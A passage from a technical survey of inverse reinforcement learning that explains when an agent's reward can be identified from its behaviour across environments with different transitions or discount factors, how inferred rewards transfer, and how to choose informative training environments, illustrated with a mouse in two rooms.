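The sum of the first two columns equals five times the sum of the last two, and this is the only linear dependence among the columns, up to scale. The rank is therefore 3, as the test requires.

The test depends only on the environments, not on the experts' behaviour, so a designer can run it before collecting any data. If there is more than one state, the agent needs at least two actions to pass the test, because with a single action the matrix has only $n$ rows and its rank is too low.

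For three experts, Rolland and colleagues stack the comparisons of the first environment with each of the other two, and the required rank is $3n-1$. Each additional expert raises the required rank by $n$.

### Changing only the discount factor

When two environments have the same transitions and differ only in the discount factor, the condition becomes simpler. The equation for $w_1$ and $w_2$ can then be rearranged as

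$$w_1 - w_2 = P_a(\gamma_1 w_1 - \gamma_2 w_2) \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side can't either. The function $\gamma_1 w_1 - \gamma_2 w_2$ must have the same expected value at the next step whatever the agent does. If only constant functions have this property, then $\gamma_1 w_1 - \gamma_2 w_2$ is constant, and the equation implies that $w_1 - w_2$ is too. Since the discount factors differ, both $w_1$ and $w_2$ must be constant.

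Rolland and colleagues express this as a requirement that the differences $P_{a_1}-P_{a_2}, \dots, P_{a_1}-P_{a_k}$, stacked on top of each other, have rank $n-1$. For the mouse there is one difference,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1, as required for two states. The condition doesn't involve the discount factors, so if it holds for one pair of different values, it holds for all of them.

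The agent's actions must therefore influence every aspect of the state. If the state includes weather that the agent cannot affect, the condition fails, however many environments are used. The condition always holds in one family of continuous problems. Cao and colleagues show that two different discount factors are always enough when an agent with a quadratic reward controls a single quantity, such as a position, that responds linearly to its actions.

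### Numerical checks

Cao and colleagues tested their theorems on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They first fitted a reward to one policy, for a discount factor of 0.95, from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy with errors on the order of 0.0001 but did not match the true reward. After they added the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the same procedure consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with small numerical errors.

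They did not check whether their two environments were value-distinguishing. Rolland and colleagues ran this check on 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35 ($2 \times 18 - 1$) in all of them. This is weak evidence about realistic environments, because the rank falls below 35 only if certain polynomials in the transition probabilities are all zero. Unless that is true for every choice of probabilities, it almost never happens when they are chosen at random.

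The second check is more informative because realistic environments have structure. Rolland and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid where the agent can move in four directions. With probability $\alpha$, it ends up in a random neighbouring cell rather than the one it chose. The reward depended on both the cell and the action. Upward moves carried no penalty, while moves to the left, down and to the right carried penalties of 10, 20 and 30 respectively.

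Two grids with the same discount factor of 0.9 but different noise levels, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, passed the test, which here requires a rank of 199. So did two grids with the same noise but different discount factors. In both cases, the calculation recovered the reward up to a constant. These experiments confirm the algebra, but they started from the exact policies, so they do not show how well the calculation works with a limited number of observations.

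### What can replace the second environment

One environment can be enough if the observer knows something about the reward in advance. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward doesn't depend on the action, as with the cheese reward, a single expert is enough to identify it when the transitions meet a certain condition. Rolland and colleagues note that this is the same condition as for two discount factors. Among the rewards that fit the mouse's behaviour at a discount factor of 0.5, only the one with $c=0$ is the same whether the mouse stays with the cheese or leaves it.

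A deadline can also help, because an agent that knows when the session ends changes its behaviour as the end approaches, and the observer learns from the change. On the last step, the mouse that likes cheese has nothing left to gain from its choice and heads for the cheese room half the time, while the mouse that likes the door does so 73% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that one environment is then enough if the reward stays the same over time, the observer knows what each final state is worth, and the agent's actions can produce varied enough histories.

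Economists often assume the missing numbers. Kang explains that knowing the reward of one action in each state is enough. A well-known study of when to replace bus engines, for example, treats the cost of a new engine as known. Kang describes setting the chosen action's reward to zero as a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is right for behaviour in the observed environment, but a wrong value leads to wrong predictions in other environments. If the observer assumes that the mouse earns nothing for staying in either room, the calculation returns the door reward.

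### What the result assumes

**The experts act optimally in both environments.** A trained agent meets this condition if it has learned each environment separately or can adapt to a change. An agent that carries over its habits from the first environment doesn't, and its behaviour in the second may reflect those habits more than its goal. The agent's policies must also reach every state. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) points out that demonstrations contain no information about rewards in states the expert cannot reach.

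**The observer knows how random the experts are.** The policy depends only on the ratio of the reward to $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is unknown but the same in both environments, the observer can still recover the reward up to a constant and a positive scale factor. If $\lambda$ is unknown and differs between the environments, the observer may infer the wrong goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, a mouse that likes the door and has a $\lambda$ of 1/9 heads for the cheese room 71.1% of the time, as does a mouse that likes cheese and has a $\lambda$ of 1. In larger problems, the equations would usually have no solution in such a case, so the observer would know something was wrong. Villin and colleagues also assume a known $\lambda$, but show that a wrong value adds an error to their guarantees proportional to how suboptimal it makes the expert appear.

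**The reward depends only on the state and the action.** In a single environment, a reward that also depends on the next state can be replaced by its average over the possible next states. But this average changes when the transition probabilities do. Suppose the mouse that likes the door earns its reward only when it gets through. With a discount factor of 0.5, it behaves exactly like the mouse that likes cheese, however often the door jams. Changing the discount factor still distinguishes the two mice.

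**The experts' randomness reflects their preferences.** Without the entropy bonus, both mice go to the cheese room and stay there for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so the second environment adds nothing. More generally, a deterministic expert shows which action is best in each state but not by how much, so the observer gets inequalities instead of equations. A reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for everything else always satisfies these inequalities. Rolland and colleagues note that their result also fails for an agent that usually takes the best action and otherwise picks one at random, because its mistakes don't depend on how good the alternatives are.

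Rolland and colleagues extend their test from entropy to other bonuses that favour spreading probability across actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour specify that the bonus must be steep enough to keep the probability of every action above zero. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow the idealized model, and leave open whether a different bonus would describe them better.

Identifying the reward this way assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. The observer can estimate each policy from how often the expert takes each action in each state, but these estimates converge to the true probabilities only with unlimited observations. With limited observations, two environments that pass the rank test can still leave the reward poorly determined if they are nearly alike.

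## How different the environments must be

The example of the mouse with two rooms shows that environments can pass the rank test and still differ too little to reveal the mouse's goal without a lot of data. A mouse that likes cheese and one that likes the door behave identically at a discount factor of 0.5, and adding a second environment with any other discount factor is enough to pass the test. At 0.9, an observer needs about 70 choices to tell the mice apart with a 5% chance of error either way. At 0.51, the mice head for the cheese room 62.5% and 62.0% of the time, respectively, and the observer needs about 115,000 choices.

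Estimates of the reward have the same problem. The rewards that fit the first environment differ in a number $c$, which is 0 for the cheese reward and 2 for the door reward. At a discount factor of 0.51, heading for the cheese room has an advantage of $0.51 - 0.01c$ over the alternative. If the observed frequency is wrong by a quarter of a percentage point, the inferred $c$ is wrong by about 1, which is half the difference between the two rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, an error of the same size in the inferred advantage changes $c$ by less than 0.03.

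### A margin for estimated transitions

If the observer also has to estimate the transition probabilities, the rank test can give the wrong result. Suppose the true matrix fails the test because some combination of its columns, besides the one for constants, equals zero. Small random errors in the estimates will usually make that combination nonzero, so the estimated matrix will pass.

Rolland and colleagues therefore add a safety margin, based on the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. The smallest is always zero here because of the constants, and the rank test asks only whether the second smallest, $\sigma$, is above zero. They prove that the true matrix passes if the estimated one satisfies

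$$\sigma > \varepsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ is the most that the error in any transition table can stretch a vector of length 1. The proof is short. Errors of this size change the whole matrix by at most the right-hand side, and by Weyl's inequality no singular value can change by more than the matrix does.

For the mouse with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, $\sigma$ is 0.33, and the margin allows an $\varepsilon$ of up to 0.18. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51, $\sigma$ is 0.0089 and $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.0088. Rolland and colleagues also show that the number of sampled transitions needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ in an earlier bound. At 95% confidence, their formula requires about 360 samples per action for the first pair of discount factors and about 116,000 for the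 nearly equal pair.

Meeting the margin guarantees only that the reward could be identified from exact policies. When the policies are estimated, $\sigma$ matters again, because solving for the value functions can magnify errors in the log probabilities by a factor of up to $1/\sigma$. For discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, $1/\sigma$ is 3; for 0.5 and 0.51, it is 112.

### The angle between two environments

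Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example where the rank condition holds but the observer infers the exact opposite of the true reward. An expert with a discount factor of 0.9 moves between two rooms, earning 1 for each step it begins in the first room and nothing for each step it begins in the second. In one training environment, every action leads to the second room with probability 0.75. In the other, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in the second room raises it to $0.25+\beta$.

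The rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero. But if $\beta$ is 0.01, a mouse that likes cheese avoids that action about 50.2% of the time, and one that dislikes cheese avoids it about 49.8%. An observer with limited data could easily confuse them.

The mistake becomes expensive in a third environment, where the mouse can stay in the empty room or move to the cheese room, which it can't leave. An agent trained on the reversed reward chooses to stay in the empty room 96% of the time. Its return, including the entropy bonus, falls 4.81 short of the best possible 16.2, averaged over the two starting rooms. (The paper's printed formula for this environment puts the choice in the other room, which would give a loss of about 1.1, but the layout described here reproduces the reported 4.81.)

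The two training environments look very different, since the mouse mostly ends up in the empty room in one and in the cheese room in the other. This difference is useless to the observer because the mouse has almost no influence on where it ends up. The environments need to differ in the subspace of reward changes that leave behaviour unaffected, and when $\beta$ is zero the two subspaces are identical.

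Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how far apart two such subspaces are by their *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The first angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constants. The second is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, so its size measures how far the condition is from failing.

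Two planes in three dimensions illustrate this. They meet in a line, like two pages of an open book at the spine. The line represents the constants, and the angle $\theta$ between the planes is the second principal angle. An observer with exact policies knows that the reward lies on both planes, and so on the line. With estimated policies, the observer knows only that the reward lies within some distance $e$ of each plane. The possible rewards then fill a tube around the line with a diamond-shaped cross-section, whose far corners are $e/\sin(\theta/2)$ from the line.

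At a right angle, this distance is $1.4e$. As the angle shrinks, the diamond becomes long and thin. In the two-room example, the subspaces are planes that meet in a line. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the angle between the planes is 15.4° and the error can reach $7.5e$. With 0.5 and 0.51, the angle is 0.46° and the error can reach $251e$.

The main theorem converts this distance into lost return. Let $d$ be the distance between two rewards, ignoring changes that don't affect behaviour in the environment at hand. An agent that optimizes one of them loses at least $\kappa d^2/2$ and at most $d^2/(2\eta)$ under the other, where $\kappa$ and $\eta$ depend on the problem. Now suppose each of the two experts is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the inferred reward. The lower bound implies that the inferred reward is within $\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\kappa}$ of each page. Dividing by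 $\sin(\theta_2/2)$ bounds its distance from the true reward, up to a constant, and the upper bound then limits the loss under any transition probabilities whatsoever to

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\kappa\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

A larger second angle therefore gives a better guarantee for every new environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. The result assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability.

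The formula is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting losses, because its constant can be very large. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and an entropy weight of 1, two of the factors in the constant multiply to about $2\times10^{12}$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are worst-case and tend to be large. They show that a different bonus, the Tsallis entropy, replaces the exponential dependence on the time horizon with a polynomial one. In their experiments on a grid with wind, transfer improved as stronger winds from two directions increased the angle.

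The observer also needs more data when the angle is smaller. Their algorithm uses a number of demonstrations per expert that grows as $1/\hat\varepsilon^2$, so halving a small angle requires 16 times as many demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later proved that $\hat\varepsilon$ can fall as $1/n$ with $n$ demonstrations from one expert, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If this rate holds for both experts, halving the angle requires only four times as many.

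With more than two experts, the theorem uses only the pair with the largest second angle, which can discard useful information from the others. For example, three environments may together identify a reward even though no two of them do. All the second angles are then zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Targets close to the training environment

An observer who has seen only one environment can still predict behaviour in others that are close enough to it. In the book picture, the observer knows which page the reward is on but not where on the page. If the new environment's page is tilted by a small angle $\theta$ from the old one, two rewards a distance $D$ apart on the old page differ by at most $D\sin\theta$ in ways that matter in the new environment.

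In higher dimensions, the relevant tilt is the largest principal angle, $\theta_{\max}$, between the two environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss by

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\kappa},\; D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\right\},$$

where $D$ is now the greatest distance between any two rewards the observer considers possible. More demonstrations reduce only the $\hat\varepsilon$ term. To reduce the other, the observer needs a closer training environment or a narrower range of possible rewards.

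The angle is small when the transition probabilities are nearly the same, but it can also be zero when they differ a lot, as with the two environments where the mouse's actions have no effect. A designer who wants a reward that works everywhere should therefore choose training environments with large angles between them. If the reward only has to work in one target environment, a single training environment at a small angle to it can be enough.

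### Predicting behaviour in one new environment

Closeness is not strictly necessary either. Rolland and colleagues ask when every reward that explains the experts in environments 1 and 2 also produces the right policy in environment 3. Let $M_{12}$ be the matrix from the rank test for the two training environments, $M_{123}$ the stacked matrix for all three, and $n$ the number of states. Prediction is guaranteed if and only if

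$$\operatorname{rank} M_{12} = \operatorname{rank} M_{123} - n.$$

In words, observing an expert in the new environment would add nothing to what the observer already knows about the reward.

This is sufficient because any reward the observer might infer differs from the true one by a change that doesn't affect behaviour in either training environment. If no such change affects behaviour in environment 3, it doesn't matter which of these rewards the observer picks. $M_{12}$ has $2n$ columns and $M_{123}$ has $3n$, so the rank condition holds when both matrices have the same number of independent column combinations that equal zero. Each combination for $M_{12}$ extends to at most one for $M_{123}$, so if the numbers are equal, all of them extend.

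The condition is also necessary. Suppose a change to the reward has no effect on the optimal policy in both training environments but does affect it in environment 3. The observer could then infer the true reward plus this change, which explains both experts perfectly but leads to a different policy in environment 3. An entropy-regularized agent has only one optimal policy, so that policy must be worse under the true reward.

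The same reasoning works for a single training environment. Suppose an observer has watched a mouse at a discount factor of 0.5 and can't tell whether it likes cheese or the door. In a new environment, the discount factor is 2/3 and the door jams on half of all attempts. If a mouse that likes the door is rewarded for trying it, then that mouse and one that likes cheese both head for the cheese room 62.2% of the time, as before, so the observer can predict the behaviour perfectly and still not know the goal.

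When only the discount factor varies, two values are sometimes enough to predict behaviour at all others. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an action that commutes with every other action, meaning that taking the two in either order doesn't change where the agent is likely to end up. They also give an example with three states and two non-commuting actions where prediction fails. Prediction still worked in their gridworld, where the edges prevent the moves from commuting exactly, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

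A more realistic test used an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, identifying the reward requires a rank of 799, but two environments with different amounts of random variation gave a rank of only 552. The condition for prediction still held for a third environment with at least 15 times as much variation as either, and the inferred reward produced the right policy there.

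### Transfer from limited data

The condition for prediction compares exact ranks, so estimation errors can change its result, as they can with the rank test. Villin and colleagues prove a graded version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with an observer who chooses which environments to see. Their bound on the loss in a new environment has two parts. The first falls roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations. The second stays the same however many demonstrations there are, and depends on how strongly behaviour in the new environment responds to reward changes that can't be detected in any training environment. It is zero when behaviour doesn't respond to those changes, which is the case that Rolland and colleagues' condition describes. Unlike the theorems based on angles, the bound doesn't require the experts to visit every state.

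Their experiments used random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, and sets of ten training environments whose principal angles they controlled. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments. When all ten training environments were about equally different, cycling through them gave a worst loss of 0.03, compared with 0.18 for staying in one. When the differences were uneven, with some environments largely repeating others, cycling helped much less, giving 0.20 compared with 0.24 for staying in one.

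The observer may also have to learn how the new environment works. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees an expert in one environment and has separate recorded transitions, without rewards, from the target environment. They fix part of the reward in advance, such as the reward for giving a patient no treatment, as economists often do, rather than try to resolve the ambiguity between rewards. If the fixed value is wrong, more data won't correct it.

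One method is to estimate the reward first and then plan with it in the target environment, but any misfit from the first step then carries over in full to the second. Hao and colleagues solve both sets of equations together, so the target's equations also affect the reward estimate. They prove that small misfits in the expert's environment then have no direct, proportional effect on the target values. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities of both environments remain. The guarantee for limited data is also weak. The bound on regret falls only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data from each environment.

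They tested both methods on a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 episodes from the expert and 25,000 from the target environment. Solving the equations together reduced the mean squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The decisions improved much less, with regret falling from 0.171 to 0.168.

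## Choosing which environments to test

The results in the last two sections mostly take the training environments as given. An observer who chooses environments one at a time can use fewer of them. The reduction depends on how freely the observer can build environments and how much of the agent's policy each one reveals.

### Building any environment at all

Amin and Singh begin with an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities. For example, a mouse might be in a building with $d$ rooms, where the reward for arriving in a room depends only on the room. The experimenter decides where each action leads and then sees the mouse's whole policy, which specifies what it would do in every room.

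The experimenter first looks for the best and worst rooms. They pair up the rooms and let the mouse either stay where it is or move to the partner room. The mouse settles in whichever of the two it prefers, so one experiment can compare up to $d/2$ pairs. The experimenter then pairs up the preferred rooms for the next experiment, and after about $\log_2 d$ rounds only the best room is left. A similar series of experiments finds the worst room.

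These two rooms set the scale, with the worst at 0 and the best at 1. In the next environment, the mouse can't leave either of them. In every other room, it can stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the best room with probability $p$ and to the worst room otherwise. It prefers the gamble when $p$ is higher than the room's reward. If that reward is 0.3, the mouse gambles at $p = 0.5$, stays at 0.25 and gambles at 0.375, so the experimenter learns that the reward lies between 0.25 and 0.375. Each room can have its own $p$, so every experiment halves the possible range for all the rooms.

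With 100 rooms, each tournament takes seven rounds. Seven halvings then narrow each remaining reward to a range of 1/128, which is less than 0.01. The total is 21 experiments, and it grows as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. The tournaments could share their environments. The losers of the first round include a worst room and are not compared with the winners again, so both searches can continue in the same environments, and 14 experiments are enough.

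These counts are so low because each experiment reveals a whole policy. The two tournaments involve 99 contests each and the gambles another $98 \times 7 = 686$ choices, for a total of 884 answers. An observer who saw only single runs would learn only one answer per run, because in these environments the mouse either stays where it is or moves once and then stays.

The search also has no step that corrects mistakes. If the mouse chose wrongly 1% of the time, about seven of the 98 binary searches would contain a wrong answer.

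The search is even shorter when each task can add a known reward to the unknown one. Amin and colleagues use this approach and need only one layout. They fix the reward of one reference room at 0. From every other room, the human demonstrator can stay or go to the reference room, and the known reward acts as a bonus or penalty for staying. Each demonstration therefore shows, for every room, whether its unknown reward is above or below a threshold the learner chose. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, eight demonstrations narrow each of them to a range of less than 0.01, regardless of the number of rooms.

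### When someone else sets the tasks

Amin and colleagues also study a learner that cannot choose its tasks. For example, a self-driving car may know that its current task rewards parallel parking, but not how much its owner minds boxing in the neighbouring cars. In each task, the agent proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than $\varepsilon$, the human is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour. The aim is to limit the total number of surprises, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

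Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in $d$ dimensions, that contains the true reward $\theta$. Here $d$ is the number of unknown rewards. The agent acts as if the reward at the centre, $c$, were the true one. Let $x$ and $x^*$ be the discounted shares of time that the agent's policy and the human's policy spend in each state. After a surprise, the human's policy is better by more than $\varepsilon$ under $\theta$ plus the task's known reward, but no better under $c$ plus the same known reward. Subtracting one comparison from the other removes the known reward:

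$$(\theta - c)\cdot(x^* - x) > \varepsilon.$$

The true reward therefore lies on one side of a flat surface through the centre, and the agent discards the other half of the ellipsoid. The smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half has at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ times the previous volume. This shrinking has to stop, because no cut ever removes a reward that is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true one in every state. Comparing the first volume with the smallest possible one shows that the number of surprises is at most

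$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 99 unknown rewards and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, that is about 164,000. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $d$ is instead the number of features, which can be much smaller.

Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ surprises, up to a constant factor. In their worst case, the right choice in each task depends only on whether one state's reward is above some threshold. The adversary sets the threshold so that both answers are equally likely given what the agent knows, so the agent is wrong about half the time, and each task halves the range of only one reward. With 99 unknown rewards, the lower bound is a few hundred surprises. The upper bound is larger by a factor of roughly $d$, and the true number could lie anywhere between them. Even the lower bound is far above eight,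 the figure for a learner who chooses the tasks and can therefore halve all the ranges at once.

An agent may rarely surprise the human and still have the wrong reward, since the tasks may never have depended on the parts it has wrong. Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could still surprise the human, the agent's estimate of the reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth in every state. But an agent that doesn't set the tasks can't bring this about.

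An agent that can choose the known rewards but not the environment is somewhere in between. After about $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ suitably chosen tasks, its error is proportional to $\varepsilon$ divided by a measure of how much the available policies differ in the direction where they differ least. If every policy collects the same amount of some combination of rewards, this measure is zero, and no choice of task reveals that combination.

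The bounds so far assume that the human demonstrates their whole policy, or at least how often it visits each state. If the human shows only one run, the bound on surprises rises to the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The run must also begin in the state where the agent went wrong, because a run from the usual starting point may never reach it.

### Choosing from a menu

Amin and Singh consider full control over an agent's environment unrealistic. For instance, an experimenter who can only move the walls of a maze can't make a single step lead from one corner to the opposite one. When only a limited set of environments is available, they propose a greedy rule that selects the environment with the largest guaranteed reduction in the volume of the consistent set, whatever the agent does there.

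This works nearly as well as planning ahead because an environment never removes more volume late in the sequence than it would have removed earlier. Let $V_n$ be the volume that the best possible strategy is sure to remove with $n$ environments. Each greedy choice closes at least $1/n$ of the remaining gap to $V_n$, so after $B$ choices the gap is at most

$$V_n\left(1-\frac1n\right)^B \le V_n e^{-B/n}.$$

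With $B = 4.6n$, the greedy rule removes at least 99% of what the best strategy would. If the best strategy needs ten environments, the greedy rule needs 47 to guarantee this.

But volume is a poor measure of accuracy when there are many states. In 100 dimensions, shortening every side of the consistent set by just 4.5% removes 99% of its volume. The greedy choice is also too hard to compute exactly, so Amin and Singh picked the best of ten randomly generated mazes in each round of their experiments and estimated the volume from 1,000 sampled reward functions.

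The experiments used a 10-by-10 grid in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The experimenter saw the agent's whole policy in each maze. The error was the largest mistake about any square's reward, averaged over 20 simulations.

- The best of 100 single mazes left an error of more than 5.
- The better of two ways of drawing mazes at random left an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes.
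- The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes and 0.27 after 25.

The random mazes did barely better than an estimate that gets the best square right but misses all five small rewards, which has an error of 1. An error below 0.5 is enough to tell a square worth 1 from one worth nothing, and only the greedy rule achieved that. Adding more random mazes also seemed to stop helping after a while, perhaps because mazes from the same distribution tend to reveal the same things.

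### Testing where a mistake would be costly

Reducing volume gives equal weight to all uncertainty about the reward, even uncertainty that would never change which actions are best. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret instead. Their learner assigns a probability to each possible reward function and uses these probabilities to calculate a policy's average regret. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the lowest average regret. An expert then gives a demonstration in the environment where this lowest average regret is largest.

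Suppose the learner thinks that a mouse likes either only cheese or only the corner, with equal probability, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

- If the cheese is in the corner, one policy is perfect in both cases, so the average regret is 0.
- If the cheese is one step to the left and the corner one step to the right, going to the wrong one loses a return of 10. The average regret is at least 5.
- If the cheese is eight steps away and the corner one step, the best compromise is to go to the corner. This loses 4.8 if the mouse likes cheese and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2.4.

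The learner would therefore pick the second maze. It would avoid a maze with both places walled off, where the regret is 0 because no policy earns any reward.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that once the highest average regret is zero, the learner's average reward function produces an optimal policy in every available environment. This guarantee depends on the learner's own beliefs, so it only helps if the true reward function is among those the learner still considers possible. There is also no bound on how many demonstrations it takes to reach zero regret.

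In one test, an expert walked to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. The learner could move obstacles and watched the expert make two runs in each maze. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and the strips of lava. A learner that saw the same maze every time found only the nearest goal. A learner that saw random mazes also failed to find all three goals, and some of those mazes had no route to any goal.

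A second set of tests used a maze with continuous movement and three simulated robots, with altered walls or physics. Each learner was given 50 runs in total. The table gives the scores in ten new environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
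| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

These results are stronger evidence for using varied environments than for choosing which ones to use. Choosing did better than random selection in two tasks and slightly worse in the other two, but with standard errors of up to 13 points, none of these differences is clear. In Swimmer, a policy that copied the expert's actions scored 130, so the altered physics can't have mattered much there. Choosing also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies the learner has to compute grows with the square of the number of rounds.

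### A guarantee for limited demonstrations

Villin and colleagues provide the missing count for an entropy-regularized expert whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They measure the information an environment provides about a direction in reward space by how strongly the expert's behaviour there responds to a small change in that direction. Information from successive demonstrations adds up. If the matrix $H_k$ holds the total after $k$ rounds and $H_P$ holds what one more round in environment $P$ would add, the gain from $P$ is

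$$g_k(P) = \max_v \frac{v^\top H_P\, v}{v^\top H_k\, v},$$

where $v$ ranges over the directions that at least one environment on the menu can reveal. The gain is large if $P$ is informative about something the learner still knows little about. It also limits how badly the learned reward can do in $P$, since the loss there is at most the gain times a factor that depends on the noise in the demonstrations.

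Ideally, the learner would always use the environment with the largest information gain, but that gain depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know yet. So it first cycles through the whole menu of environments, then chooses among them using its current estimate of the reward.

Each choice adds information in the direction where it was scarcest, and this lowers the gain from every environment that reveals the same direction. If there were only one direction and each round added one unit of information, the gain after $k$ rounds would be $1/k$. With $d_U$ directions, the largest gain falls roughly as $d_U/k$. After $n$ rounds with $m$ runs in each, the worst loss in any environment on the menu is then at most of the order of

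$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The number $d_\star$ is proportional to $d_U$ when transitions are deterministic, and larger when random transitions make the demonstrations noisier. Several runs in a row in the same environment count as much as runs in different ones, up to a limit on $m$, which is useful when an environment is expensive to rebuild.

For a learner that chooses its environments, the number available affects only the length of the warm-up. For a learner that keeps cycling through them, the same analysis gives a bound in which the number of environments replaces $d_U$. With 1,000 environments that differ in only five reward directions, the bound for choosing is 200 times lower than the bound for cycling. Both are upper bounds, so cycling may do better in practice than this comparison suggests.

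The warm-up is the weak point because the amount of information it must collect grows with the fourth power of the length of a run, and the learner can't calculate when it has enough. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues simply used a third of the budget for it.

The experiment used a menu of 100 random mazes with 49 squares and three goals of different value. A learner that chose its mazes from the start, without a warm-up, did as well after 20 runs as a learner that cycled through the mazes did after 100. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it requires the warm-up. The version with a warm-up needed about 60 runs to catch up with the one without.

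The learner often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, an entropy-regularized expert wanders evenly, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed mazes with no reachable goal as yielding no information.

When the ten training environments differed from one another by uneven amounts, cycling through them gave a worst loss of 0.20 in unseen environments. Choosing which environment to use reduced this to 0.13 without a warm-up and 0.14 after one, while the regret-based rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues gave 0.17. The learner concentrated on environments that resembled many of the others and on the one that resembled them least. When the ten were about equally different, the learner used them almost evenly and did hardly better than cycling. The theorem doesn't explain the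 improvement, because the reward has more than ten dimensions here and the bound for choosing is therefore no better than the bound for cycling.

If no environment available for testing reveals a reward direction, even the best choice of environments won't reduce the loss that direction causes in unseen environments.

### When the teacher knows the reward

Larian and colleagues study how a teacher who knows the true reward can choose environments to convey it to a learner. The teacher aims to use as few environments as possible, and then as little feedback as possible. A designer who trains an agent is in a similar position.

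The proof of the theorem about single environments constructs a wrong reward by changing the true one enough to reverse a comparison between routes in the second environment, while leaving every comparison in the first unchanged. If the cheese is in the corner in the first environment, this means shifting a weight of $c$ from the cheese to the corner. If the second environment is a corridor with the cheese one step away on one side and the corner one step away on the other, it excludes the resulting rewards $(1-c, c)$ only when $c$ is above 0.5. The theorem guarantees that the second environment excludes some wrong reward, but not that it excludes every wrong reward.

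The teacher first lists every inequality that feedback in the training environments could impose on the reward. It then applies the greedy method for set cover twice, with inequalities in place of wrong goals. The first pass chooses environments that together cover the list, and the second chooses the feedback within those environments.

The tests included 50 gridworlds and 50 mazes with lava, and the greedy teacher left ten of each unused. A second teacher gave the same amount of feedback but drew it at random. With demonstrations, the greedy teacher used an average of 4.3 gridworlds and 5.5 lava mazes, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for the random teacher. These differences are small, but the greedy teacher's learner had no regret in the unused gridworlds and almost none in the unused lava mazes, while the random teacher's learner had some in both. The choice of environments and feedback mattered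 more than the number of environments.

The kind of feedback also affects how many environments the teacher needs. A demonstration shows that one route is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point, so it imposes many inequalities at once. An emergency stop shows only that standing still was better than continuing on one route. With emergency stops alone, the greedy teacher needed 12 lava mazes instead of 5.5, and a map of all 50 lava mazes still shows an average regret of 0.188. With unlimited feedback, rankings of arbitrary pairs of routes narrow down the reward the most, because they also cover routes that no good demonstration would include.

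### What the guarantees assume

The methods make different demands on the agent and on what the observer can see.

| Source | What the observer sees | How the agent behaves | Form of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | The whole policy, or single runs for the greedy rule | Exactly optimally | One number per state |
| Amin and colleagues | How often the human visits each state, or single runs | Exactly optimally | One number per state, or a weighted sum of known features, plus a known task reward |
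| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Single runs | Better actions are more likely | One number per state |
| Villin and colleagues | Single runs | As an entropy-regularized expert with known $\lambda$ | Weighted sum of known features |
| Larian and colleagues | Feedback that the teacher selects | The teacher's feedback is never wrong | Weighted sum of known features |

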